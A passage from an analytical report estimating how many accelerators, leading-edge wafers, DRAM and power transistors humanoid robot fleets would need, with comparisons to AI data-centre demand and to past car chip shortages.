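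Physical robots may tolerate reduced precision less well. *Q-WAM* (2026) tested two 4-bit models that predict future camera images along with movements. They succeeded in 56% and 76% of attempts, about 9 and 7 points below the 16-bit versions. Going below 4 bits is riskier. In *ActQuant* (2026), simple rounding to 2.6 bits cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO from 96.9% to 4.5%, but choosing more carefully which numbers to protect brought it back to 92.1%. Both methods reduced the memory needed from 14.3 to 2.7 GB.

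Four bits therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption for robots that are short of DRAM, with some loss of reliability.

### On board or in a data centre

A data-centre accelerator is so much faster than a Jetson that it can make up for the network delay. Nvidia's B100 has 29 times the memory bandwidth of a Jetson Thor. The table gives modelled times from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* for one π0 call, including network delay and assuming perfect software.

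| Where π0 runs | Time per call |
|---|---|
| Thor, inside the robot | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby, over WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby, over 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre, over 4G | 273 ms |

Splitting the model between robot and server does not help much. The action expert needs the language model's intermediate results, and downloading those over WiFi 7 takes 44 ms, longer than the server takes to run the whole model.

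Delay is therefore a weak reason for on-board computing in a building with good WiFi, and the risk of a lost connection is a stronger one. The system in *ROSA* leaves a small processor in the robot for motor control and emergency stops. If an answer arrives late, the robot can stop, return to a safe position, try again or call a person. A robot running machines in a finished fab could probably work this way, but one on a construction site, where the network may be poor or not yet installed, has more need for on-board computing.

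Sharing also means that fewer chips sit idle. An on-board processor has little to do while its robot charges, and often while the robot carries out a chunk of actions. A shared accelerator can serve other robots during that time, and it can process several requests as a batch, fetching the parameters once for all of them. With eight Nvidia H200 accelerators and up to 64 virtual robots, *ROSA* achieved up to 12 times the output of a system that gave each robot its own accelerators. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since eight unshared accelerators can serve at most eight robots. Compared with simpler ways of sharing, *ROSA* achieved up to 2.4 times the output.

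### Accelerators per robot

The number of robots one accelerator can serve depends heavily on how quickly each robot needs an answer. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026) ran π0.5 for virtual robots on an Nvidia H800 and required that the robots run out of movements no more than 1% of the time. One H800 could serve a single robot if it needed a new chunk of movements every quarter of a second, eight robots if each needed one every half second, and at least 32 if each needed one every second.

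These results fit a simple formula:

accelerators per robot = r × t × d ÷ u

Here r is the number of calls per second while the robot works, t is the accelerator time per call in seconds, d is the duty cycle (the share of time the robot works) and u is the share of the accelerator's time spent on useful work. In He's tests, a batch of eight calls took 249 ms, or 31 ms per call. For a robot that makes two calls a second and never rests, the formula gives 0.06 accelerators if the chip is always doing useful work. The measured figure was 0.125, or one accelerator for every eight robots, so u was about 50%. One accelerator may be able to serve somewhat more than eight robots, because the next fleet size He tested was 16.

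The next table, calculated for this reference, assumes that robots work 80% of the time and that accelerators are busy 50% of the time.

| Accelerators per robot | Assumptions that would produce it | Accelerators for 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Two calls a second, 31 ms each, as measured on an H800 | 1,000,000 |
| A hundredth | One call a second, 6.2 ms each, as modelled for π0 on an H100 | 100,000 |
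| A thousandth | One call every five seconds, 3.2 ms each, as modelled for π0 on a B100 | 10,000 |

The hundredth depends on near-perfect software on the accelerator, though batching could make up for some of the loss if the software is less efficient. The thousandth is too little for a data centre to steer a robot continuously, since even a 50-movement chunk lasts only 2.5 seconds at 20 movements a second. It fits a robot that controls itself and occasionally gets help from the data centre. If the ten million robots are one year's production, data centres would have to add this many accelerators every year while the fleet grows.

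The table leaves out the planner, which could need more computing than the fast model. He recorded 80 simulated tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed π0.5, then replayed their pattern of requests on a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, running on four H800s. Those four accelerators could serve about 20 active robots, or about five robots per accelerator. At that rate, ten million robots working at once would need about two million accelerators for planning alone. Adding the fast model, at eight robots per accelerator, brings the total to about 3.3 million.

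Memory was again the limit. The planner builds up a long record of images and results, with a median of 78,000 tokens per request, and the accelerators keep a processed copy of each robot's record to avoid processing it again. With 32 robots, the copies no longer fitted in memory, the accelerators spent most of their time reprocessing records, and output fell from 2.4 to 0.6 requests a second. Allowing only 16 robots to be active at a time brought it back to about 2.2. Real planners could need more computing, because a frontier model may well be much larger than 27 billion parameters. They could also need less, because this one was consulted almost constantly. Astra took a median of 7.8 seconds to answer, and the robot then moved for a median of one second before the next request.

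### Harder tasks and leaner models

Building a fab is far harder than anything in these tests. A robot that installs pipes or repairs a lithography machine has to work for hours, use tools and notice its own mistakes, whereas a typical LIBERO task in He's recordings involved about 20 seconds of movement. In *LoopQ*, modest changes to the camera, lighting and layout lowered the success rate of the model π0.5 by 9 to 17 percentage points and that of UniVLA, another model, by 40 to 44, mostly for reasons unrelated to quantisation.

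Extrapolating from scaling trends, Vishwanathan and colleagues expect general-purpose robots to need models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, an 81-billion-parameter version of π0 runs at 9.6 calls a second on a B100. At two calls a second, and with the same duty cycle and utilisation as before, each robot would need a third of an accelerator. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 41 GB and fit in a T5000's memory, but we calculate that fetching its parameters would limit the robot to about three calls a second. The model would be too big for a 32 GB module, so a robot maker could no longer save DRAM by choosing one.

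Large efficiency gains are reducing how much computing robots need. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a model that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 in under 1 GB of memory. *BitVLA*, which stores most parameters in about one bit each, needs 1.4 GB, compared with 15.1 GB for the older OpenVLA. Both were tested on the LIBERO benchmark, so it isn't clear how much of the saving would hold on harder tasks.

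A robot can also use only so much processing speed. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) divided a robot's movements into stretches limited by the control system and stretches limited by how fast the hardware could safely move, and found that most were already limited by the hardware. For tasks like those, a faster processor would add little. Robot makers could use the gains from better software to buy a cheaper chip or to run a larger model, in which case demand for chips would not fall.

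## Processor and memory demand from one million to one billion robots a year

Denain and Rivière's highest plausible figure for 2030 is ten million humanoids a year. If each had one large processor and 144 GB of memory, they would need about 8% of the wafers TSMC processes at 3 nm in 2026 and 3% of that year's DRAM output. A hundred million robots a year would need about 80% and 29%, and a billion would need several times the 2026 output of both. These shares were calculated for this report, and several of the inputs are assumptions that could be off by a factor of two or more.

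### Wafers for the main processor

The number of wafers depends on how many working processors each one yields:

wafers needed = robots × processors per robot ÷ working dies per wafer

A standard approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer is:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, this gives 177 − 33, or about 143 dies. If 80% of them work, each wafer supplies about 115 robots, and a million robots need about 8,700 wafers.

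The die size and the 80% yield are both assumptions. The die, for a processor in the class of Nvidia's Thor, is a little under half the size of the largest die that current lithography machines can print in one exposure (about 858 mm²). At the defect rate used earlier, one per 10 cm², only 67% of the dies would be flawless, but Nvidia can sell some of the others as smaller Jetson models.

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer output by node, so the total has to be estimated from outside figures. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that phone chips will use 437,000 wafers in 2026 on N3, TSMC's family of 3 nm processes. They expect AI hardware to take just under 60% of N3 output, leaving about 40% for phones and other processors. If phones took all of that 40%, total N3 output would be 437,000 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.1 million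 wafers. The total is probably somewhat higher because PC processors take part of the 40%, so the robots' share would be slightly lower than calculated here.

N3 is a useful yardstick because the main accelerator families are moving to it in 2026, though Thor is probably a 4 nm chip. TSMC also has leading-edge lines besides N3, so robots would take a smaller share of all leading-edge wafers than of N3 wafers.

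On these assumptions, N3's 2026 output would be enough for about 126 million robots if nobody else used it. Ten million robots would need 87,000 wafers, a fifth of what phones use. A hundred million robots a year would need just under two fabs that each process 40,000 wafers a month, and a billion would need about 18.

Some robots may have more than one large processor, as Figure 02 already does with its two GPUs. DIGITIMES's *人形機器人「大小腦」雙系統架構 仰賴多元規格邊緣運算力處理器推動* (2026) describes an industry consensus on dividing the work into three layers: a "brain" processor for reasoning and planning, a "cerebellum" for the fast control loops that keep the robot balanced, and smaller chips for the joints and sensors. A second 400 mm² leading-edge chip would double every wafer figure above. But DIGITIMES sees openings in the lower two layers for makers of car chips and of FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure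 after manufacture. Many of those products use older nodes, so a second processor would probably add less than the first.

### Memory at 32, 144 and 200 GB per robot

The memory calculation is simpler, because it needs no die size or yield:

gigabits needed = robots × gigabytes per robot × 8

The middle case is 144 GB, the amount of memory Tesla plans to pair with AI6, a future chip for its Optimus humanoid. Tesla originally planned 216 GB, according to *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026). The low case is 32 GB, the amount in Nvidia's upcoming T3000 module. It would suit makers of simpler robots, who TrendForce expects will keep using cheaper chips. The high case is 200 GB, from a Micron forecast. Avnet, an electronics distributor, gives a similar range for humanoids, with 16 to 128 GB of LPDDR5 or 32 to 256 GB of the faster LPDDR5X.

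All three cases assume robots use LPDDR. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) describes HBM as unsuitable for onboard use and lists LPDDR5X among the leading options, along with memory that can do some of the calculation itself.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that halving shipments of consumer devices would free 55.4 billion gigabits of DRAM, about 14% of demand in 2026. This implies total DRAM demand of about 396 billion gigabits that year. The table, calculated for this reference, compares robots' needs with that total and with N3's 1.1 million wafers.

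| | 1 million robots a year | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 8,700 | 87,000 | 870,000 | 8.7 million |
| Share of 2026 N3 output | 0.8% | 8% | 80% | 800% |
| Share of 2026 DRAM demand, at 32 GB each | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% | 65% |
| At 144 GB each | 0.3% | 3% | 29% | 290% |
| At 200 GB each | 0.4% | 4% | 40% | 400% |

In the same analysis, a 10% fall in consumer shipments would free about 11 billion gigabits of DRAM, or 3% of demand, and Chiam and colleagues don't think that would noticeably ease the 2026 shortage. Ten million robots with 144 GB each would add almost the same amount to demand. They would make a tight market a little tighter, but they probably wouldn't create a shortage by themselves. But a hundred million robots would need slightly more DRAM than all of 2026's consumer devices combined.

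Measured by wafer area instead of bits, a hundred million robots would take about 25% of DRAM capacity, not 29%. HBM makes up about 9% of the bits but uses about three times the wafer area per bit, so the industry has more capacity than a count of bits suggests. The share could also be higher than 29%, because some of the demand may consist of orders that nobody can fill. TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said demand for memory is 50% higher than supply. If the 396 billion gigabits include all of that excess, actual output is only 264 billion, and a hundred million robots would need 44% of it.

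Robots would take a larger share of LPDDR than of DRAM as a whole. Consumer devices use about 111 billion gigabits of DRAM a year, so phones can't use more than that. Ten million robots with 144 GB each would therefore need at least a tenth as much LPDDR as all the world's phones. Wccftech's *Nvidia Rubin AI platform will devour more LPDDR memory in 2027* reports a forecast that AI servers will need far more LPDDR than phones in 2027. Over several years, robots' share of all DRAM is the better guide, because manufacturers can move wafers between types of DRAM. Their share of LPDDR would matter more if robot production surged suddenly.

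Simpler robots could also add to memory demand. Denain and Rivière counted about 49 million wheeled robots and drones made in 2025. If each had 8 GB of memory, the bottom of Avnet's range for mobile warehouse robots, their combined memory would equal 0.8% of 2026 DRAM demand, the same amount as 2.7 million humanoids with 144 GB each.

### How many accelerators the same chips would make

The AI computing that robots would displace is clearer when measured in accelerators than as a percentage of industry output. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 wafers, a quarter of the N3 wafers used for phones, could make 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. That is about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, compared with 115 robot processors. The processors for 18 robots would therefore use as much leading-edge wafer area as one Rubin, and those for ten million robots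 would use as much as 560,000 Rubins or 1.2 million TPUs.

A robot that needs much less than an eighteenth of a Rubin's time would therefore save leading-edge silicon if it did its AI processing in a data centre and could keep only a small, cheap chip on board. The data-centre loads calculated earlier ranged from a tenth to a thousandth of an older accelerator per robot, so many robots could need that little, though one with a demanding planner might not.

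Memory gives a similar result. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, 50% more than Blackwell. They expect HBM4, the generation Rubin uses, to need nearly four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM per bit, so Rubin's HBM takes as much wafer area as about 1,150 GB of LPDDR. Each Nvidia Vera processor has 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM and serves two Rubins, which adds 768 GB per Rubin. One Rubin with its share of a Vera therefore uses as much DRAM production capacity as about 13 robots with 144 GB each, and ten million robots use as much as 750,000 Rubins.

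Adding the two figures would count some Rubins twice, because every Rubin needs both processor wafers and memory. If AI companies bore the entire loss, building ten million robots a year would reduce their supply by about 750,000 Rubins annually, with memory as the tighter limit. At 32 GB per robot, the memory would be equivalent to only about 170,000 Rubins, and processors would be the tighter limit. In practice, phone and PC makers would bear some of the loss, depending on who was willing to pay most for the chips.

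### What the memory industry expects

Counterpoint Research forecasts that the processors in humanoids will need 8,300 terabits of DRAM in 2026 and 172,000 terabits in 2030, according to The Korea Daily's *Humanoid memory market* (2026). It expects the average robot to have 19 GB in 2026 and 39 GB in 2030. Dividing total memory by memory per robot gives about 55,000 robots in 2026 and 550,000 in 2030. The 2026 figure fits Counterpoint's own forecast of more than 50,000 shipments, and the 2030 figure is close to market forecasts from IDC and others.

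The twentyfold rise therefore combines a tenfold increase in robots with a doubling of memory per robot. *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략* (권, 2026) attributes part of the growth to more complex models, including world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Even after this rise, humanoids would need only about 0.04% as much DRAM as the world demands in 2026. The Korea Daily quotes an analyst who thinks faster growth in humanoids could free the memory industry from its usual booms and busts, but they could not do so at 0.04% of the market.

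Counterpoint's averages also imply that most robots have far less memory than the top-end machines. If the average is 19 GB, at most 15% of the humanoids sold in 2026 can have the T5000's 128 GB, even if the others had none. By the same reasoning, at most a fifth of those sold in 2030 could have 200 GB.

Micron expects much more memory per robot, although its estimate has changed during the year. PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs* reported an estimate of 300 GB for both driverless cars and humanoids. In June, Micron executives put a humanoid's needs at about ten times those of a car with advanced driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* (2026). By the end of September, the estimate was more than 200 GB, plus several terabytes of flash storage.

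According to 권's fuller account, Mehrotra said that Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves without a person ready to take over, typically need 200 GB, and that humanoids would eventually need a similar amount. News reports often present the figure as an estimate for humanoids, but the forecast seems to rest more on an analogy with cars than on an analysis of robot software. The largest robot-control model in the *BitVLA* comparison used only 17 GB, and a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A robot could fill 200 GB by running several large models at once, but that amount seems more likely for expensive robots than for the average robot.

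Micron also stands to gain from forecasting high demand, as do its competitors. *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that all three big DRAM makers are developing products for robots. This motive doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but some of them fail a simple check.

According to TechSpot, Micron expects "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, to become a bigger source of memory demand than AI data centres. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026. Even with 200 GB of memory each, it would take about 65 million robots a year to use as much DRAM wafer area as that HBM, and data centres also buy a lot of ordinary DRAM. The near-term market forecasts TechSpot cites range from 250,000 to 1.2 million robots a year by 2030.

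Cars could make Micron's claim more realistic. If each of the roughly 90 million cars made each year had 200 GB of DRAM, together they would need the equivalent of 36% of 2026 DRAM demand. Robots might then have to compete for LPDDR with cars as well as phones and servers.

Micron's other argument, that robots could keep memory demand high even if the AI boom ended, is weak for this decade. A 10% fall in HBM demand would free enough wafer area to make memory for about 6.5 million robots with 200 GB each, at least five times as many robots as in those market forecasts for 2030.

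SK hynix's timetable seems easier to defend. TechRadar's *Supply shortage to persist through 2030* reports that the company expects memory to stay scarce through 2030 and expects robots and self-driving cars to add to demand after that. TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* reports that Micron expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. In both accounts, other buyers are causing the shortage, and robots would arrive during it or soon after.

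TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) warns that current forecasts may underestimate demand from humanoids and other physical AI. If Counterpoint is right, leaving humanoids out of a 2030 forecast would make almost no difference. If factories made ten million robots with 200 GB each, the forecast would miss DRAM demand equal to 4% of the 2026 total, which is 93 times Counterpoint's figure.

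Many forecasts for later decades count robots in service instead of robots made each year. TechSpot cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 930 million humanoids by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion a year. If all 930 million were sold in one year, they would average only about $5,400 each, so the figure is presumably the size of the fleet. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining that fleet would take 93 million new robots a year, which corresponds to the table's column for a hundred million robots. If each lasted only three years, as in Todd's calculation of running costs, it would take 310 million a year.

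### Which assumptions matter most

The next table, calculated for this report, gives a low and a high value for each assumption and shows how much the choice changes the result.

| Assumption | Low-demand value | High-demand value | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots made in 2030 | 250,000 | 10 million | 40 times |
| Memory per robot | 19 GB | 300 GB | 16 times, for memory |
| Area of the processor die | 200 mm² | 800 mm² | 6.6 times, for wafers |
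| Large processors per robot | 1 | 2 | 2 times, for wafers |
| Yield of a 400 mm² die | 80% | 67% | 1.2 times, for wafers |

The number of robots matters most. Robots in 2030 would need DRAM equal to 0.01% of 2026 demand if all the low values are right, and 6% if all the high ones are. Even 6% is too little to dominate the memory market, so memory per robot becomes critical only if annual output goes well past ten million.

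Large processor dies could make ten million robots a year a serious burden on leading-edge fabs. At the defect rate implied by the 80% yield, a wafer gives about 274 working dies of 200 mm² but only 41 of 800 mm². Ten million robots would need 22% of N3's 2026 output with one 800 mm² processor each, or 44% with two.

A robot with two 800 mm² processors would have about as much processor silicon as a data-centre Blackwell. It would be hard to run on a battery, because even the much smaller computer in a T5000 can use 130 W. High demand is more likely to come from robot makers keeping the die at a moderate size and selling far more robots than expected.

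Memory per robot is the easiest of these quantities to change when supplies are short, since a smaller processor requires a new design. Tesla showed this by cutting memory from 216 to 144 GB, a change that alone would let the same amount of DRAM supply 50% more robots.

### What happens as supply grows

The shares so far compare future robots with chip output in 2026. Fabs will make more chips by the time anyone builds a hundred million robots a year, so the real shares will be lower. The table shows the shares for three possible rates of growth in leading-edge wafer and DRAM output, starting from the 2026 figures. In all three cases, robot output doubles every year from 10 million in 2030, as described earlier, and each robot has one 400 mm² processor and 144 GB of memory.

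| Yearly growth in chip supply | 10 million robots, 2030 | 100 million robots, 2034 | 1 billion robots, 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% of wafers, 2% of DRAM | 37% of wafers, 14% of DRAM | 280% of wafers, 100% of DRAM |
| 20% | 4% of wafers, 1% of DRAM | 19% of wafers, 7% of DRAM | 107% of wafers, 39% of DRAM |
| 30% | 3% of wafers, 1% of DRAM | 10% of wafers, 4% of DRAM | 44% of wafers, 16% of DRAM |

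Growth in chip supply at these rates only delays the problem, because robot output is growing much faster. If chip supply grows 20% a year while robot output doubles, the robots' share rises by two thirds every year. Robot processors would pass a fifth of leading-edge output in early 2033 if supply grows 10% a year, and only about two years later, in mid-2035, if it grows 30%. If the robots' share exceeds 100%, there would not be enough of those chips to build them all, so their makers would have to slow production or use smaller processors and less memory.

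New capacity may also have buyers waiting for it. Chiam and colleagues find that HBM is taking up most of the growth in DRAM wafer capacity. If that continues, there could be little DRAM left for robots even as the industry grows. Robots that needed only 1% or 2% of total output could still need a large part of what was left after AI companies had signed their contracts.

Robots could eventually get processors from production lines that AI hardware no longer uses, but they probably couldn't get DRAM this way. Chiam and colleagues expect AI hardware to move from N3 to N2, TSMC's next generation, and later processes. Robots could then use the N3 lines, just as Orin modules use an 8 nm process that data-centre accelerators no longer use. N3's 2026 output would be enough to make processors for more than a hundred million robots a year, unless TSMC converted the lines or other customers kept them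 full.

Older memory is less likely to become available in the same way. Robots, phones and AI servers all use recent generations of LPDDR, and older generations can become unavailable, as LPDDR4 did for Nvidia's older robot modules. If robot output approaches a hundred million a year, robots may therefore compete with AI hardware for memory for longer than they do for processors, even though they would use a smaller share of the total.

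## Motor-drive, power and control chips, and what past shortages of them did

A humanoid may have only one or two large processors, but it has dozens of microcontrollers and hundreds of power transistors. These cheap chips matter to robot makers even though they don't compete with accelerators for wafers, because AI data centres now buy power chips in large quantities and shortages of similarly cheap parts have stopped car factories twice since 2020.

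### Driving one joint

Most robot joints use a brushless motor, which has three sets of windings, called phases, around a rotor containing magnets. The drive sends current through the phases in a timed sequence, so that their combined magnetic field rotates and pulls the rotor around. The drive must therefore turn a battery's steady voltage into three varying currents. The battery typically supplies about 48 V, according to Texas Instruments, an American maker of power and control chips.

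Each phase has a pair of transistors, one connecting it to the battery's positive side and one to the negative side. If the positive-side transistor is on 70% of the time, the phase gets an average of 70% of the battery's voltage, and the drive shapes the current by adjusting that percentage. A robot-joint drive from EPC, which makes gallium nitride chips, switches 100,000 times a second. Having both transistors on at once would short-circuit the battery, so the drive pauses for 50 billionths of a second between turning one off and the other on.

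A three-phase motor drive with two transistors per phase has six in total. Monolithic Power Systems, another chip maker, lists six MOSFETs for a typical drive, along with gate drivers, current sensors, a position encoder and the microcontroller that times the MOSFETs' switching.

A motor drive can have fewer chips than transistors. EPC's drive fits on a board 32 mm across because it uses three chips, each containing a pair of transistors and their gate driver. Space is even tighter in a robot's hand, since the hand and wrist typically need eight or more motors. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a common solution that puts all six transistors, the gate driver and the current sensors in one chip.

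### The count for ten million robots

Thirty motors is a reasonable number for a current humanoid with simple hands, but more dexterous designs need many more. An industrial arm has 6 to 12 independent directions of movement, and Texas Instruments says the most advanced humanoids have up to 70. A distributor's product page, Future Electronics' *Infineon CoolGaN™ Transistors & GaN-Based Solutions*, lists more than 70 joints and up to 600 power switches. That many switches could drive 100 three-phase motors, though some may be in the battery and charging circuits.

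The figures in the table were calculated for this reference, assuming one microcontroller per motor, 5 mm² of silicon per transistor, 10 mm² per microcontroller and 60,000 mm² of working chips per 300 mm wafer.

| | 30 motors per robot | 100 motors per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Power transistors in one robot | 180 | 600 |
| Microcontrollers in one robot | 30 | 100 |
| Power transistors for 10 million robots | 1.8 billion | 6 billion |
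| Microcontrollers for 10 million robots | 300 million | 1 billion |
| Wafers for both | 200,000 | 670,000 |
| Fabs needed, at 40,000 wafers a month | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The chip sizes are guesses, and a hip motor needs much larger transistors than a finger motor. Even if the real chips are three times as large, about four fabs could supply ten million very dexterous robots a year. A hundred million robots a year would need 4 to 14 fabs on the original assumptions, and a billion would need 40 to 140. At that scale, someone would have to build the fabs years in advance.

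The average European-built car has at least 2,000 discrete parts (single transistors and diodes) and standard logic chips, according to S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*. Infineon (2026) cites a forecast of about 91 million cars and other light vehicles for 2026. If each had 2,000 of these parts, together they would use 182 billion a year, and the transistors for ten million robots would add 1% to 3%. This percentage understates the strain on the supply of power transistors, because most of a car's small parts are simpler and cheap cars have fewer of them.

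The joint drives of a 48 V robot have more in common with the pumps, fans and power steering of an ordinary car than with the main motors of electric cars. Those motors run at several hundred volts, so they need different transistors.

Robots look more significant by value. Infineon estimates that each humanoid needs $500 of chips, and All About Industries confirms that this excludes the large AI processor. Ten million humanoids a year would therefore need $5 billion of the kinds of chips Infineon sells. That is slightly more than the €4 billion (about $4.5 billion) of power chips that Infineon, one leading supplier, expects to come close to selling to data centres in its 2027 financial year, although the $500 also covers microcontrollers and sensors.

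### Silicon, silicon carbide and gallium nitride

A power transistor must block the full supply voltage when it is off and waste as little energy as possible when it is on. In silicon these aims conflict, because blocking a higher voltage requires a thicker layer of material, which has more resistance. Silicon carbide (SiC) and gallium nitride (GaN) can withstand much stronger electric fields, so the layer can be thinner.

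| Material | Main advantage | Use in an AI data centre | Use in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Cheap | Last conversion step, beside the processor | Most joint drives |
| SiC | Low losses at high voltage | Steps between the grid and the rack | Little need at 48 V |
| GaN | Very fast switching, so surrounding parts can be smaller | Steps in between, and server power supplies | Compact joint drives |

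Robots and AI servers overlap most in their use of GaN chips. Electronic Design's *GaN Powers High-Efficiency Motor Joints in Humanoid Robots* says that a GaN stage from Texas Instruments takes up less than half the space of the MOSFETs it replaces, which makes it attractive for elbows and fingers. In servers, Infineon is seeing a rapid increase in designs that use GaN for intermediate steps in power conversion.

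Data centres need more of all three because each rack of accelerators uses so much power. Pan Dawei, who runs Infineon's business in Greater China, told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that 100 kW used to be a lot for a rack. Racks of 200 to 600 kW are now appearing, and the next generation may approach 1 MW.

A 1 MW rack would draw about 21,000 amps at 48 V but 1,250 amps at 800 V. The heat a cable gives off rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would waste nearly 280 times as much power at 48 V as at 800 V. In 2025 Nvidia proposed supplying racks with 800 V direct current, and much of the industry is now preparing to switch.

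The switch uses semiconductors to do work previously done by iron and copper. A conventional transformer changes voltage with magnetic coils and has no power transistors. A solid-state transformer uses transistors to turn medium-voltage current from the grid into 800 V direct current, and takes up less space. Several of Infineon's cloud customers are still testing solid-state transformers, so most of the resulting chip demand is yet to come. Inside the racks, power supplies up to 18 kW can combine silicon, SiC and GaN, but Infineon plans to use SiC and GaN in its 30 kW supplies.

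Infineon estimates that an AI data centre contains $100 to $250 of power semiconductors per kilowatt, averaging about $175. At that average, each new gigawatt needs $175 million of them. At Infineon's estimate of $500 per humanoid, that equals the amount for 350,000 humanoids, many times the number that factories will make in 2026.

### Rationing in 2026

In May 2026, Infineon told analysts that its AI power products were "on allocation", meaning rationed among customers. It was also moving wafer-processing capacity to these products from its high-voltage chips for electric cars. Too many companies had built capacity for those car chips, and falling prices had made the business unprofitable. As with DRAM, demand from data centres can divert capacity from another industry even when the two buy different chips.

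By August the shortage had spread. Infineon reported rising lead times and more customers willing to pay extra for fast delivery. Its order backlog grew from about €25 billion in March to nearly €30 billion in June. Several large data-centre customers had signed or were negotiating multi-year agreements to reserve capacity. These agreements were together worth high single-digit billions of euros, with part to be paid in advance, and few robot makers could match those terms.

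Infineon's sales show how quickly data centres' share is growing. The company sold them €2.2 billion of chips in the year to September 2026, including €1.7 billion for AI, according to trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). Its new forecast is nearly €4 billion, which would be about 80% more in a year. Morningstar's *Chip Maker Infineon Lifts AI Sales Goal on Strong Data-Center Demand* (2026) describes the new forecast as an increase from €2.5 billion, but that older forecast covered only products for AI, so the €2.2 billion is a fairer comparison.

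Qian (2026), in *AI“吃电”！20家芯片厂商集体涨价，英飞凌回应*, reported that about 20 chip makers had started a new round of price increases by July, mostly of 10% to 25%. Some power parts for AI servers had gone up by as much as 85% in the previous round. Some products took about a year to arrive, partly because buyers were ordering more than they needed.

Infineon's Pan attributed the price increases mainly to raw material costs, but these can't be the whole explanation, because higher costs alone would not have made the chips more profitable. The profit margin of Infineon's Power & Sensor Systems division, which then included its AI power products, rose from 20.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 30.8% in the third, according to Evertiq's *Infineon expects more than 20% growth as data centre power nears €4 billion* (2026). Higher volumes account for part of the rise, but Infineon also expected higher prices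 for AI products to help.

Liu (2026), in *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage*, found that suppliers expected the market to stay tight for years. Qian cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that manufacturers will add little capacity over the next three years for MOSFETs and IGBTs, a type of high-voltage silicon switch. Chip makers are investing in AI power products instead. If the forecast is right, a surge in robot production before 2029 would meet a tight market for the ordinary transistors in robots' joints, even though robots would need little capacity.

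New capacity is coming slowly. Infineon opened a €5 billion fab in Dresden in July 2026, months ahead of schedule and three years after construction began. It is also expanding SiC production in Malaysia, on lines it can convert to GaN, and preparing to make GaN on 300 mm wafers in Austria. But it also expected unused capacity to cost it about €650 million in its 2026 financial year. A company can evidently ration some chips while the lines for others are partly idle, so a robot maker's access to parts could depend on which transistor it had chosen.

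### The car chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

Carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic closed their factories in early 2020. Chip makers sold the capacity to the electronics industry, which was booming as people worked from home. Demand for cars then recovered much faster than carmakers had expected, but the fabs were full.

A U.S. Department of Commerce survey of more than 150 companies found that buyers' median demand for chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Their median stock had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five, so a brief interruption at a supplier could shut down a factory. *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data* (Leopold, 2022) quotes the survey's finding that the main bottleneck was a lack of fab capacity.

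S&P Global Mobility estimated that the shortage reduced vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter alone. Carscoops reported that S&P estimated further losses of 3 million vehicles in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023, for a total of about 13 million. S&P considered the shortage mostly over by July 2023, more than two years after it began to reduce production.

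Other estimates of the number of cars lost in 2021 range from 9.6 million, by LMC Automotive, to 11.3 million, reported by Fortune (2022). The estimates differ because lost production is hard to measure. S&P compared carmakers' announcements with the production it had expected, according to Mobility Outlook's *Semiconductor Shortage Is Mostly Over* (2023). Some of the lost sales were only delayed, since buyers who could not get a car in 2021 often bought one later.

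Many of the missing chips cost a few dollars or less, but lacking one can stop a production line because a car can't be sold without a working brake controller. Carmakers would have paid ten times the usual price, but a higher price does little to speed up wafer processing or fab construction, and carmakers have to test a replacement part before they can rely on it. Margins on cheap chips are normally too thin for their makers to keep spare capacity.

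Companies that could change their designs were delayed less. Elon Musk said Tesla spent much of 2021 rewriting code, switching chips and cutting the number each car needed, according to autto.pt's *Car industry confident chip crisis will ease by end of 2022* (2022). Other carmakers dropped features or saved their chips for particular models.

### The Nexperia dispute of 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and standard logic chips that often sell for a few cents. A European car contains 2,000 such parts, and Nexperia may make up to 600 of them. In September 2025 the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of the company on national security grounds. According to Just Auto, on 4 October China restricted exports of the chips Nexperia produced in China.

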